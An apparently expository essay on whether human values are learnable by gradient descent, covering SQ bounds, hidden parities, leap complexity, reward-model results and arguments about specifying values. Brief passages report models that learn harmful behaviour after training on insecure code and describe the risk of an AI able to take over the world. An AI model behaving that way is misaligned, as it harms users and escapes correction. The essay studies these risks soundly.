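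Malach and colleagues also show that if three-layer networks can't weakly approximate a single fixed target, even with a width that grows faster than any polynomial, then gradient descent on a deeper network barely changes the loss. Their example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2<sup>*n*</sup> equal stripes, labelled alternately +1 and −1. The rule takes one line to state and a network with *n* layers can compute it, but for *n* = 100, a network with ten layers of 100 units has a loss of at least 0.9999. The theorem assumes exact gradients, well-behaved starting weights, smooth units (so not ReLUs) and inputs spread evenly over a space with few dimensions.

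### A hidden parity behind an easy feature

The theorem on kernel classes is about weak learning, and a class can be easy to learn weakly but infeasible to learn well. In Reyzin's example, the label is true if the first bit is true or if a hidden parity is true. The first bit is true on half of all inputs, so their label is true. On the other half, the label equals a parity of the other bits, which is true half the time. A learner that predicts from the first bit alone is right on 75% of inputs.

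Always answering "true" also scores 75%, because three-quarters of the labels are true. Comparing the learner's 75% with the 50% expected from a coin toss would give it credit for accuracy it could have reached without reading the input.

To see what remains, write *v* for the first bit and χ for the parity, each +1 when true and −1 when false. Then

label = (1 + *v*)/2 + (1 − *v*)χ/2.

The first part is the best prediction from simple features. The second is the *residue*, which is what remains after subtracting that prediction. The residue equals the parity when the first bit is false and 0 otherwise. Only the residue differs between targets in the class, so a learner can identify its target only from the residue's correlations.

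Reaching even 75.5% accuracy requires being right on 51% of the inputs whose first bit is false, which is a correlation of 0.02 with one of 2<sup>100</sup> parities. By the basic SQ bound, this takes at least about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> queries if the tolerance is 0.02 on that half of the inputs.

The class is easy to learn weakly, so its ordinary SQ dimension is small and doesn't reveal the problem. Any two functions in the class agree wherever the first bit is true and are uncorrelated elsewhere, so their correlation is exactly 1/2. Reyzin gives the dimension as 1, but under his definition it is 2. Two functions with a correlation of 1/2 meet the limit of 1/*d* for *d* = 2, but three would need correlations of at most 1/3.

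Learning theorists use the *strong SQ dimension* when the goal is high accuracy on a fixed distribution. It is the largest *d* for which the class contains *d* functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most γ in absolute value and within 1/*d* of one another. The ordinary SQ dimension requires correlations near zero, but here they only need to be nearly equal, so the functions can share a common part. The ceiling γ excludes functions too similar to be worth telling apart. In Reyzin's example γ is 0.9, and two functions with a correlation of 0.9 differ on 5% of inputs.

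All correlations between different functions in the hidden-parity class equal 1/2, so every function counts toward the strong dimension. Reyzin gives this dimension as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, but the exact number is 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> because including the first bit in the parity doesn't change the label. For 101 bits, the weak dimension is therefore 2 and the strong dimension is 2<sup>100</sup>.

Early success is weak evidence that the rest is learnable, and the level at which learning stalls can be much higher than 75%. Suppose the label is true whenever any of six bits is true or the hidden parity is true. The parity then decides the label for only one random input in 64. Predicting from the six bits alone is right 99.2% of the time on random inputs, and improving on that is as hard as before. Whether human judgements contain a similar hard-to-learn part is an empirical question.

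### When boosting closes the gap

*Boosting* is a standard way to turn a weak learner into a strong one. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the inputs that the latest rule misclassified and runs the weak learner again. At the end, it combines the rules by a vote. According to Reyzin, Schapire proved in 1990 that every weakly PAC-learnable class is also strongly PAC-learnable, and Aslam and Decatur extended boosting to statistical queries in 1998. Their bound for an error of ε is on the order of *d*<sup>5</sup> log²(1/ε) queries.

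Here *d* is the largest SQ dimension of the class under any input distribution. Boosting keeps changing the distribution, so it needs a learner that does better than chance on every distribution it might produce.

The signed majority on 1001 inputs satisfies this condition. When each input is multiplied by its sign, the sum is odd and has the same sign as the label, so the sum times the label is always at least 1. The average of this product is therefore at least 1 under every distribution. So however the algorithm reweights the inputs, at least one of the 1001 signed inputs has a correlation of 1/1001 or more with the label and is a useful rule by itself.

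In the hidden-parity class, boosting runs out of useful rules. Suppose the first rule predicts from the first bit. It is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, all with a false first bit, and boosting raises their share of the weight to a half. A rule that always predicts true is now right on 83% of the weight, so it becomes the second rule. The third round goes back to the first bit, which is right on 70%, and the fourth to "always true", which is right on 64%. Over these rounds, the share of weight on inputs with a true first bit falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/7, and from the second round on, the chosen rule's advantage over chance shrinks with it.

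A vote among these rules depends only on the first bit, so its accuracy on the original inputs never exceeds 75%. To exceed that, the weak learner would have to beat chance on inputs whose first bit is always false. On those inputs every target is a pure parity, so the *d* in Aslam and Decatur's bound is at least 2<sup>100</sup>.

### Staircases and leaps

Learning the first bit gives no help with the hidden parity, but in other targets the easy parts lead to the hard ones. Consider

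*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, and *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> alone,

where the three relevant bits are hidden among *n*. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare these two targets. Any method with fixed features needs at least on the order of *n*³ examples for either one. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to *n*, but that is not enough for the product alone.

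*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), by the same three researchers, calculates how long the product takes to learn. In *online* SGD, which uses each example once, learning the product takes on the order of *n*² steps, while learning the sum takes on the order of *n*. For *n* = 100, that is about 10,000 steps for the product and 100 for the sum, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The difference comes from the starting weights, which are around 1/√*n* for each input. When the target is the product, the gradient for a unit's weight on *x*<sub>1</sub> is proportional to its weights on *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> multiplied together, which is about 1/*n*, so all three weights have to grow together from a tiny signal. When the target is the sum, SGD learns it term by term. The term *x*<sub>1</sub> immediately produces a large gradient for the first weight. Once that weight has grown,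 *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> produces a large gradient for the second, and *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> then does the same for the third.

*Leap complexity* generalises this. Every function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. Let *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>*m*</sub> be the sets of bits used by the parities whose weights aren't zero. Put them in an order and count how many new bits each set adds to those before it. The leap is the largest of these counts, for the order that makes it smallest:

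Leap = min over orders of max over *i* of |*S*<sub>*i*</sub> \ (*S*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *S*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)|.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard fully connected network needs on the order of *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps of online SGD for a leap of *k*, and about *n* steps if *k* is 1. For *n* = 100 this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 100 |
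| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>4</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub> | 1 | 100 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub> | 2 | 100 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> | 3 | 10,000 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub> | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> is true, or a parity of five other bits is true | 5 | 100,000,000 |

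In the second row, the four-way product adds no new bits, because each of its bits also matters separately. The same is true of the earlier toy rule, in which an outcome is good only if people are happy and their beliefs are true. With *a* for happiness and *b* for true beliefs, the rule equals (−1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*)/2, which has a leap of 1. Considerations that interact in complicated ways can still be easy to learn if each also matters on its own.

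In the third row, adding the intermediate term *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> to the four-way product reduces the estimate from a million steps to a hundred. This term affects the label itself, whereas the examples in the chain-of-thought experiments listed the intermediate results separately.

The conjecture assumes that the target depends on a fixed, small number of inputs, and that all inputs are equally likely or normally distributed. Abbe and colleagues have proved a version of it for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on certain targets with normally distributed inputs. Some targets with a leap of 1 are exceptions, because their coefficients are so symmetrical that a two-layer network can't learn the targets in about *n* steps. Such coefficients make up a vanishingly small share of all possible coefficients.

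The count also doesn't reflect the size of the coefficients. Adding 0.001*x*<sub>1</sub> to a target can lower its leap, but detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes around a million examples.

One experiment used a network with 300 hidden units, trained on 100 inputs. The target had four terms, which used the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned them in that order, and the error stayed flat for a long time before each drop. A flat training curve can therefore mean either that the network is about to learn the next term or that it cannot learn the rest.

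How far a learner gets up the staircase depends on how much data it has. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) quantifies this for a method that refits a kernel predictor a few times. With slightly more than *n*<sup>*p*</sup> examples, the method learns the largest part of the target with a leap of at most *p*. In the paper's example, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>6</sub>, the first three terms form the largest part with a leap of 1, because the last term adds two new bits at once. Slightly more than *n* examples therefore guarantee that the method learns the first three terms, but not the fourth.

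### Information exponent and generative exponent

For normally distributed inputs, the leap also counts repeated use of the same direction. If the target depends on a single direction, so that the label is *g*(*z*) with *z* the input's position along it, the leap equals the information exponent. The formula uses the Hermite polynomials, He<sub>1</sub> = *z*, He<sub>2</sub> = *z*² − 1, He<sub>3</sub> = *z*³ − 3*z* and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when *z* is normally distributed:

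information exponent of *g* = the smallest *k* ≥ 1 for which the average of *g*(*z*) × He<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*) is not 0.

For *g* = He<sub>3</sub> the exponent is 3, so online SGD needs about *n*² steps. But a learner that can transform the labels first has an easier problem. The square of He<sub>3</sub> has an average product of 36 with He<sub>2</sub>, so squaring every label reduces the exponent to 2. Replacing every label by its sign reduces it to 1, because the sign has an average product of about −0.44 with *z*. The *generative exponent* is the smallest information exponent that any transformation *T* of the labels can achieve:

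generative exponent of *g* = min over *T* of the information exponent of *T*(*g*).

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) introduced the generative exponent in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. They proved that when the exponent is *k* and the input has *n* dimensions, statistical query (SQ) learners need on the order of *n*<sup>*k*/2</sup> samples, whereas about *n* would suffice with unlimited computation. They also constructed smooth targets with arbitrarily large generative exponents.

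This trick doesn't help when the label has only two values, because any transformation of +1 and −1 just rescales the label and adds a constant. The two exponents are therefore equal. If value is a function with yes-or-no outputs, a learner gains nothing by transforming the judgements, though it might learn more from graded ones.

If SGD takes two steps on the same example, it can transform the label without being programmed to. The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the label, so the second gradient contains higher powers of the label. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that this helps only if the first step is large enough. With a very small learning rate, the higher powers are too weak to matter, and SGD needs as many examples as it would if it used each one only once (online SGD). This may explain why the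 best known guarantees for training on the full data set in infinitesimally small steps still depend on the information exponent, even though such training reuses every example at every step.

They also analyse a variant that updates the second layer with learning rate η and then the first layer on the same example, which adds the squared label to the update. For He<sub>3</sub>, training takes about *n*² or *n*/η² steps, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 inputs, this is about 100 million steps for any η up to 0.01, a million for η = 0.1 and 10,000 for η = 1. A simulation with 50 inputs showed the same two phases. The target and the data were the same throughout, so the number of steps SGD needs depends on the training set-up as well as the target.

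*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) combines the two ideas for targets that depend on several directions. After finding some of the directions, a learner can use the input's position along them, together with the label, to look for the next one. The generative leap exponent *k* measures the difficulty of the hardest stage. Damian, Lee and Bruna give an algorithm that needs about *n*<sup>*k*/2</sup> samples, or *n* if *k* is at most 2, and prove that no method in a broad class based on low-degree polynomials can do better. For polynomials and for ReLU networks that depend on a few directions, *k* is at most 2.

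Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that large exponents are mostly fragile. Reusing data, changing the loss or slightly perturbing the target gets around a high information exponent. Generative exponents above 2 usually depend on exact cancellations that a small change to the target destroys, with parity-like targets as the notable exceptions. For a target that depends on few directions, a parity-like residue is therefore a more credible obstacle to learning than a high exponent alone.

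Noise and large numbers of components can make even these milder targets hard to learn. Defilippis and colleagues consider functions that are unchanged when *z* changes sign, with noise added to the labels. If the signal-to-noise ratio is λ, recovering the direction takes on the order of 1/λ samples per input with unlimited computation, but 1/λ<sup>β</sup> with the best algorithm of a standard iterative type. The exponent β is the smallest power of the function that correlates with He<sub>2</sub>, which is 1 for He<sub>2</sub> and 2 for He<sub>4</sub>. At λ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that algorithm therefore needs about 10,000 samples per input for He<sub>4</sub>, while 100 would be enough with unlimited computation.

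The same exponent applies when the target is a sum of *p* such functions along different directions, because the components a learner hasn't yet found act as noise for the others. Telling the components apart takes on the order of *p* samples per input in principle and *p*<sup>β</sup> in practice. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) proves a stronger result for sums whose number of components grows as any fixed power of *n*, however small. Each component can have a generative exponent of at most 2, which makes it easy to learn separately, while the exponent in the SQ bound for the whole sum can be arbitrarily large.

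The signed majority also combines many components, yet it is easy to learn. So the number of components in human value, such as those on Frankena's list, doesn't determine how hard their sum is to learn.

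## What data on human judgements show about each property

Nobody has measured the description length of human values or proved that any part of them is hard for gradient methods to learn. But researchers have trained many models to predict what people prefer or approve of, and each property would affect the accuracy of these models differently.

### How accuracy would behave

A target with a long description and no hard part would behave like the signed majority on 1001 inputs. A learner that knows only some of the signs can add up those inputs with their signs and ignore the rest. Its accuracy is about 53% with 10 signs, 60% with 100, 75% with 500 and 90% with 900. Accuracy keeps rising as the learner finds more features, and no small group of features gives high accuracy.

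A rising accuracy curve still doesn't measure the target's description length. If the signs came from the binary digits of π instead of coin tosses, a short program could generate the target, but a learner that works by averages would need as many examples as before and its accuracy would follow the same curve.

A hard residue makes a learner's accuracy plateau. In Reyzin's hidden-parity example, the learner stays at 75% accuracy however many examples it gets, although two people who knew the rule would agree on every case. Evidence of a hard residue would therefore be a gap between the accuracy at which training stalls and the accuracy that human agreement makes possible.

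Plateaus have other causes too. Label errors, disagreements between raters, and information that the raters had but the model lacks all limit accuracy. On a staircase target, learning can also stall for a long time before the next drop in error.

### The ceiling set by human agreement

Suppose each yes-or-no case has a right answer, and each rater independently gives it 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but a model that is always right matches a rater on 80%. A model can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other.

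Collecting more labels for each case helps to distinguish noise in the labels from patterns that are hard to learn. If nine raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. A perfect model's score would therefore rise from 80% against single raters to 98% against majorities. A model stuck at 75% accuracy by a hidden parity would rise only from 65% to 74%, because averaging removes the raters' errors but not the model's.

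*TripScore* (2025) corrects for noise in this way when testing a model that scores travel plans. Annotators chose among three labels and agreed on 71.7% of cases, which implies that each gave the right label 83.9% of the time. A perfect model would therefore match an annotator on 83.9% of cases. The tested model matched on 60.3%, so noise explains only part of its errors. The calculation assumes that annotators err independently and that every case has one right answer. The second assumption is doubtful for moral questions on which people hold different but consistent views.

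Some published ceilings need checking against chance. *TASTE* (2026), a graphic design data set in which five designers voted on each pair of images, reports an average accuracy of 0.741 for one designer against the others. But it calculates this as the share of the five votes on the winning side, so the designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would score 0.69 on average.

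*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids a similar circularity by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to score the model. The paper treats a score above the ceiling as a warning that test labels have leaked or the ceiling is wrong, not as superhuman performance.

A model can fall far short of the accuracy that rater disagreement allows even when the judgements it misses are not hard to learn. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's estimates of how safe places look with people's ratings of the same images. Raters disagreed so much that, with about 7.4 ratings per image, no model could be expected to exceed a correlation of 0.737. The model reached 0.262, about 35% of that ceiling. But its estimates depended on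 captions, which can leave out whatever made a place look unsafe.

### Reward models on everyday preferences

A reward model predicts which of two AI responses a person would prefer, and developers use such models to train chatbots. One common test consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that earlier open reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, matched 59% to 64% of these votes. Their own models, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, did better:

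| Parameters (Qwen3 models) | Share of Arena votes matched |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% |
| 4 billion | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 70.6% |

Label quality accounted for much of the difference. Selecting pairs and correcting their labels improved on a model trained on the small starting set, while adding 12 million unselected pairs did not. The earlier plateau was therefore at least partly due to bad data rather than a limit on what gradient descent could learn.

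It is unclear how far 70.6% is from the ceiling. Each Arena comparison has only one user's vote, so these data can't show how often a second user would agree. If a typical vote matched a common standard 75% of the time, there would be little left to learn, but at 95% there would be a lot.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a plateau more directly. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes show which answer they preferred. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, the error measure fell steadily as the training data grew. On tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the largest model improved throughout and the smallest didn't improve at all. On subjective preferences, none of the models improved with more data, and some got worse.

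Wang and colleagues suspect that this result comes from noisy labels and a conflict over style, though it looks like evidence that part of human preference is hard to learn. Their models learned to favour concise answers, while many Arena voters like long ones. Adjusting for length and formatting put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still didn't help, and they don't explain why. The training and test labels also came from different people judging different things, so the result tests whether preferences learned in one setting transfer to another. It doesn't show that a model trained on Arena votes would stop improving as more votes were added.

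The training record shows the model learning simple features first. It was right 82% of the time from very early on when voters had preferred the longer answer, but when they had preferred the shorter one, it started at 57% and improved slowly for the rest of the run. The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after 12.6 million examples, as it does when a model learns a staircase target, although this happened in a single run and the loss had already been falling slowly.

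A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board matched 62.9% of Arena votes, and one trained on the same number of pairs from the whole site matched 62.8%. Some features that make a mathematical answer popular evidently also predict preferences about other subjects.

### Explaining preferences with readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tried to identify such features. They analysed seven data sets of human preferences, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Their method has four steps:

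1. A language model converts each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request".
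4. A simple statistical model uses the features to predict which response people chose.

The study scores predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The 32 features reached an average of 0.672, and a reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. The study reports that the features capture 67% of the reward model's advantage over chance and 84% of the advantage available from the embeddings. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, attributed much of the predictable signal in six data sets to 5 to 10 concepts.

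The strongest features are mostly about format, directness and refusal. In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowers it by 31. As a check, Movva and colleagues compared the features with annotators' written reasons for 5,000 choices. The reason matched one of the active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

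These results are clear evidence that preferences correlate with simple features, which is what weak learning requires. They are much weaker evidence that preferences have a short description. Adding more than 32 features barely improved the predictions, but a phrase like "refuses user's request" is a short description only for a reader who already understands requests and refusals. The embeddings have 1,536 numbers by default, so computing 32 features from them takes about 49,000 weights, or roughly 790,000 bits at 16 bits each. That total excludes the embedding model, and the resulting predictor is only a rough one.

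The reward model closed the gap between 0.672 and 0.766 by gradient descent, so that gap isn't a hard residue. What remains above 0.766 could be a hard residue, noise or disagreement. Larger reward models did about equally well, which is compatible with all three.

Disagreement between people certainly accounts for some of the plateau. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in one data set prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while the majority prefer lists. Flippant jokes make a response more popular on Reddit and Arena but less popular in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. A model trained on a mixture of these data sets, without being given the source of each label, would reach a plateau even if each group were perfectly consistent.

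### A scaling law for many values

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) calculate how many examples DPO needs when the data contain many different values.

In their model, each of *K* values has its own direction in the network's representation, at right angles to all the others. Statements that agree with the value form a cluster on one side, and statements that conflict with it form a cluster on the other. With *Q* training examples from each cluster, the share of new statements that the model gets wrong after a limited amount of training is at most 2*KQ*²e<sup>−*Q*/45</sup>. To bring this bound down to 5% takes:

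| Number of values | Examples per cluster | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 2.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,440 | 2.9 billion |

The number of examples needed per value grows with the logarithm of the number of values. A million unrelated values would have a long description, but each would need only about 64% more examples than if there were ten. The theory therefore describes a target that, like the signed majority, has a long description but is easy to learn.

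The theorem's assumptions make learning easy. All values are equally common, responses are one token (roughly a word) long, and training changes only the network's last layer. The clusters are also tight, since a typical statement lies at most about 0.07 from the centre of its cluster, while the centres for and against a value are 2 apart. No value depends on a hidden combination of features, so the theorem isn't evidence about whether real values do.

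The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than the table suggests. The bound holds only with a certain probability, and for ten values, the main text's formula gives a negative minimum for that probability until each cluster has more than 150,000 examples. Im and Li's figure of 875 examples per value illustrates the error formula but isn't a guarantee. Taken literally, the condition on probability makes the required number of examples grow with the square of the logarithm.

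Im and Li tested the assumptions on statements expressing different personas, such as a preference for avoiding financial risk. In an open model with 8 billion parameters, the directions for different personas were nearly perpendicular once a component common to all of them was removed. When they trained models on 1 to 16 personas for the same number of steps, the models with more personas learned more slowly. They tested only statements that resembled the training statements and left unfamiliar cases for later work.

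### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a philosophical argument about unfamiliar cases in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People act on only a small fraction of the things they care about, so an AI that watches their behaviour has to predict the rest. For example, most people have never had a chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Yet anyone can predict this about a stranger, because people value their health and a scorpion threatens it.

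De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values aren't irreducibly complex, because people value many things as means to others. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects,

where r(*o*) is the value that *o* has for its own sake. Impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 10%. The vaccine raises her expected value from −20 to −10, so it is worth 10 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

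This structure can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. An AI that knows what someone values most and what she believes about the world can work out her view of a new medicine or an unprecedented disaster without any labelled examples of either. Adding values of this kind to a description that already includes those beliefs also makes it only slightly longer.

The best objection is that the formula takes r as given. Everything on Frankena's list belongs to r, so reasoning about vaccines and flu doesn't shorten it. De Font-Reaulx himself says the evidence counts against the simplest candidate for r, pleasure and pain. His argument therefore reduces the number of values an AI has to learn separately, but it doesn't show that the basic values are simple.

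He also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief. Someone might want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. The formula predicts that they value smoking, but it doesn't determine whether an AI should help them smoke.

### Whether a few dimensions are enough

Some people who work on alignment suggest that the basic values are simple, and that perhaps ten underlying dimensions explain most judgements. One reason is that the brain may have evolved to steer behaviour through a few reward signals. Another comes from experiments on language models. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful medical advice and praise Hitler, and researchers have found that one or a few directions in the model's internal representation largely control this change.

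Fewer dimensions would make learning easier. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that a certain number of demonstrations is enough for an AI to imitate an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of *k* features. That number grows as *k* log *k*, so going from 1,000 features to 10 reduces it by a factor of nearly 180. Fewer demonstrations might also be enough, so this doesn't show that learning 1,000 features is infeasible.

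A small number of dimensions doesn't imply a short description either. A model might use one direction to represent how much a text is about chess, but a text's position along that direction doesn't specify the rules of the game. The network's other weights contain what the model has learned about chess, and the same applies to a direction for goodness. The description length of goodness includes everything needed to compute a text's position along that direction.

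Even if a few dimensions explain most judgements, the rest may not be learnable. In the earlier example with six simple bits and a hidden parity, a plot of accuracy against the number of features would level off after six, and someone looking at it might reasonably take the remainder for noise.

### Ordinary and unusual cases

Models can predict average moral judgements very well on familiar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. The scenarios came from earlier psychological research, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Even if none were, the model could reach that correlation without learning a residue like the one in the six-bit example, which decides one case in 64 and so would affect only about seven of the 464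 scenarios.

A feature can also predict ordinary judgements without being part of what people value. In one of the data sets that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to prefer a response if it emphasised environmental sustainability. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model that learned to penalise responses for emphasising sustainability would do well on similar questions and badly on questions about the environment.

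People's judgements of ordinary cases correlate with features that gradient descent can learn, so over those cases human value is very unlike a pure parity. The data don't measure the description length of human value or rule out that parts of human value are hard to learn in unusual cases, where there are few labels and familiar features may stop predicting people's judgements.

A direct test would collect many independent labels for each case in a large set of unusual cases, then train models on increasing amounts of these data. If accuracy stalled well below the ceiling, researchers could add people's explanations to the training examples, since correct intermediate steps make even a large parity learnable. A large improvement would suggest that the judgements contain a learnable pattern that the models had failed to learn from the final labels alone. No improvement would be harder to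 interpret, because people might have left out the steps that mattered.

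## Arguments that complex values cannot be written down, learned or found by training

Five arguments about AI start from the complexity of human value. Four conclude that giving an AI the right values is hard, and the fifth concludes that complexity is no obstacle. "Complex" has more than one meaning across these arguments, so distinguishing description length from difficulty of learning undermines some of them and leaves others intact.

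### Writing values down by hand

1. A complete specification of human value, usable without further human data, is very long.
2. People can't write a specification that long and get it right.
3. So programmers can't give an AI human values by writing them into its code.

This argument depends on only one claim from the theory, that human values have a long description. It doesn't involve a learner, so results about gradient descent neither support nor weaken it, and it still holds.

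A team trying to write down human values wouldn't know what to write, because people rely on most of their values without being able to state them. The length would be manageable by the lower guess quoted earlier, which put a description of human values at about 100 megabytes, similar to the size of large software projects. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day, or about 6,000 characters, would need about 46 years to produce that much text, and a team of 100 would need less than six months.

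Yudkowsky says that specifying "worthwhile happiness" by hand would be at least as hard as hand-coding a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats, a task he calls impossible. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but a programmer who tries to express this ability as rules about pixels soon has to handle cats seen from behind, cats under blankets, and foxes, which also have pointed ears.

Learning from examples has since solved the problem of recognizing cats. In a public contest that ended in 2014, the winning neural network distinguished photographs of cats from photographs of dogs with about 99% accuracy. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, found the network's rule by adjusting a very large number of weights, and those weights are the only full statement of the rule that the engineers have. The comparison therefore supports the argument against hand-coding values but gives no reason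 to expect that learning them will fail.

The conclusion also applies only to goals that programmers write out in full. A fairly short program can direct an AI to learn from people, and developers write principles for chatbots in ordinary English. Those principles work only because the model has already learned what words such as "honest" mean, so their length is closer to a conditional description length.

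### Training that misses some kinds of case

1. Human value has many independent parts.
2. The training cases involve only some of them.
3. The parts that appear in training don't determine the others.
4. So an AI that judges every training case correctly may judge a new kind of case wrongly.

Yudkowsky makes this argument when he says that an AI trained to do good things on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. The argument requires that the facts be independent and the data limited. It doesn't require SQ-hardness, because even a learner with unlimited computing power can't recover information that its data don't contain.

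A signed majority shows how this can happen even when the target is easy to learn. Suppose that 901 of the 1001 inputs appear in the training data and the other 100 never do. The learner can find the signs of the 901 inputs from training, but it has no information about the other 100. It is still right about 90% of the time on later cases that involve all 1001 inputs, but does no better than chance on cases that depend entirely on the missing ones. This failure would barely affect the learner's score on a test with few such cases.

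Short targets can have the same gap. If one bit is +1 in every training example, a parity that includes that bit and a parity that omits it give identical labels throughout training but disagree whenever the bit is −1. The argument therefore doesn't require a target with a long description, but a target with many independent parts has more parts that the training data could fail to cover.

How much this matters depends on how much data a learner needs. If a consideration arises in one case in 100,000 and a learner needs 1,000 relevant cases to learn its weight, the learner needs 100 million cases in all. Engineers can reduce that number by deliberately looking for rare cases. Many values also have reasons in common. For example, people value vaccines and dislike scorpions in the bedroom for the same reason, so an AI that understands that reason doesn't need labels for both.

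Some cases are much harder to include. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an introductory series on AI alignment, describes a "distributional leap" from situations in which an AI can't do catastrophic harm to situations in which it could take over the world. Developers can't safely test an AI in the second kind of situation, because a failure might be impossible to correct. They can simulate one, but then they have to judge whether the AI would behave the same way in the real situation. The coverage argument is strongest for these cases, and the separation doesn't change it.

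### "Too complex for gradient descent"

1. Human value has a long description.
2. Gradient descent can't learn targets with long descriptions.
3. So gradient descent can't learn human value.

The second step is false, because gradient descent can learn a signed majority on a million inputs, which takes a million bits to describe. To repair the argument, someone would have to replace that step with the claim that some important part of human value has almost no correlation with anything the network can pick up during training.

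With the new claim, the argument no longer needs value to have a long description. A parity on 100 bits also has almost no correlation with simpler features, and it can be described in only 100 bits. If part of value behaved like that, standard training would probably miss it, however short the description of value was. A long description wouldn't cause the problem if no part of value behaved that way.

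The longest descriptions do make low correlation likely. A random truth table on 100 bits typically has a correlation of around one part in 10<sup>15</sup> with any feature fixed in advance, so gradient descent would have almost no signal to follow. But that table takes about 10<sup>30</sup> bits to describe, while the highest guess quoted earlier for human values was 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, which is more than 10<sup>17</sup> times shorter. Human value is therefore very different from a typical function on 100 inputs, even if its description is enormous by ordinary standards.

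Preference data also count against the repaired claim when it is about value as a whole, because simple features predict people's choices better than chance. The claim could still be true of a part of value that these features miss and that matters in unusual cases, but nobody has shown that such a part exists.

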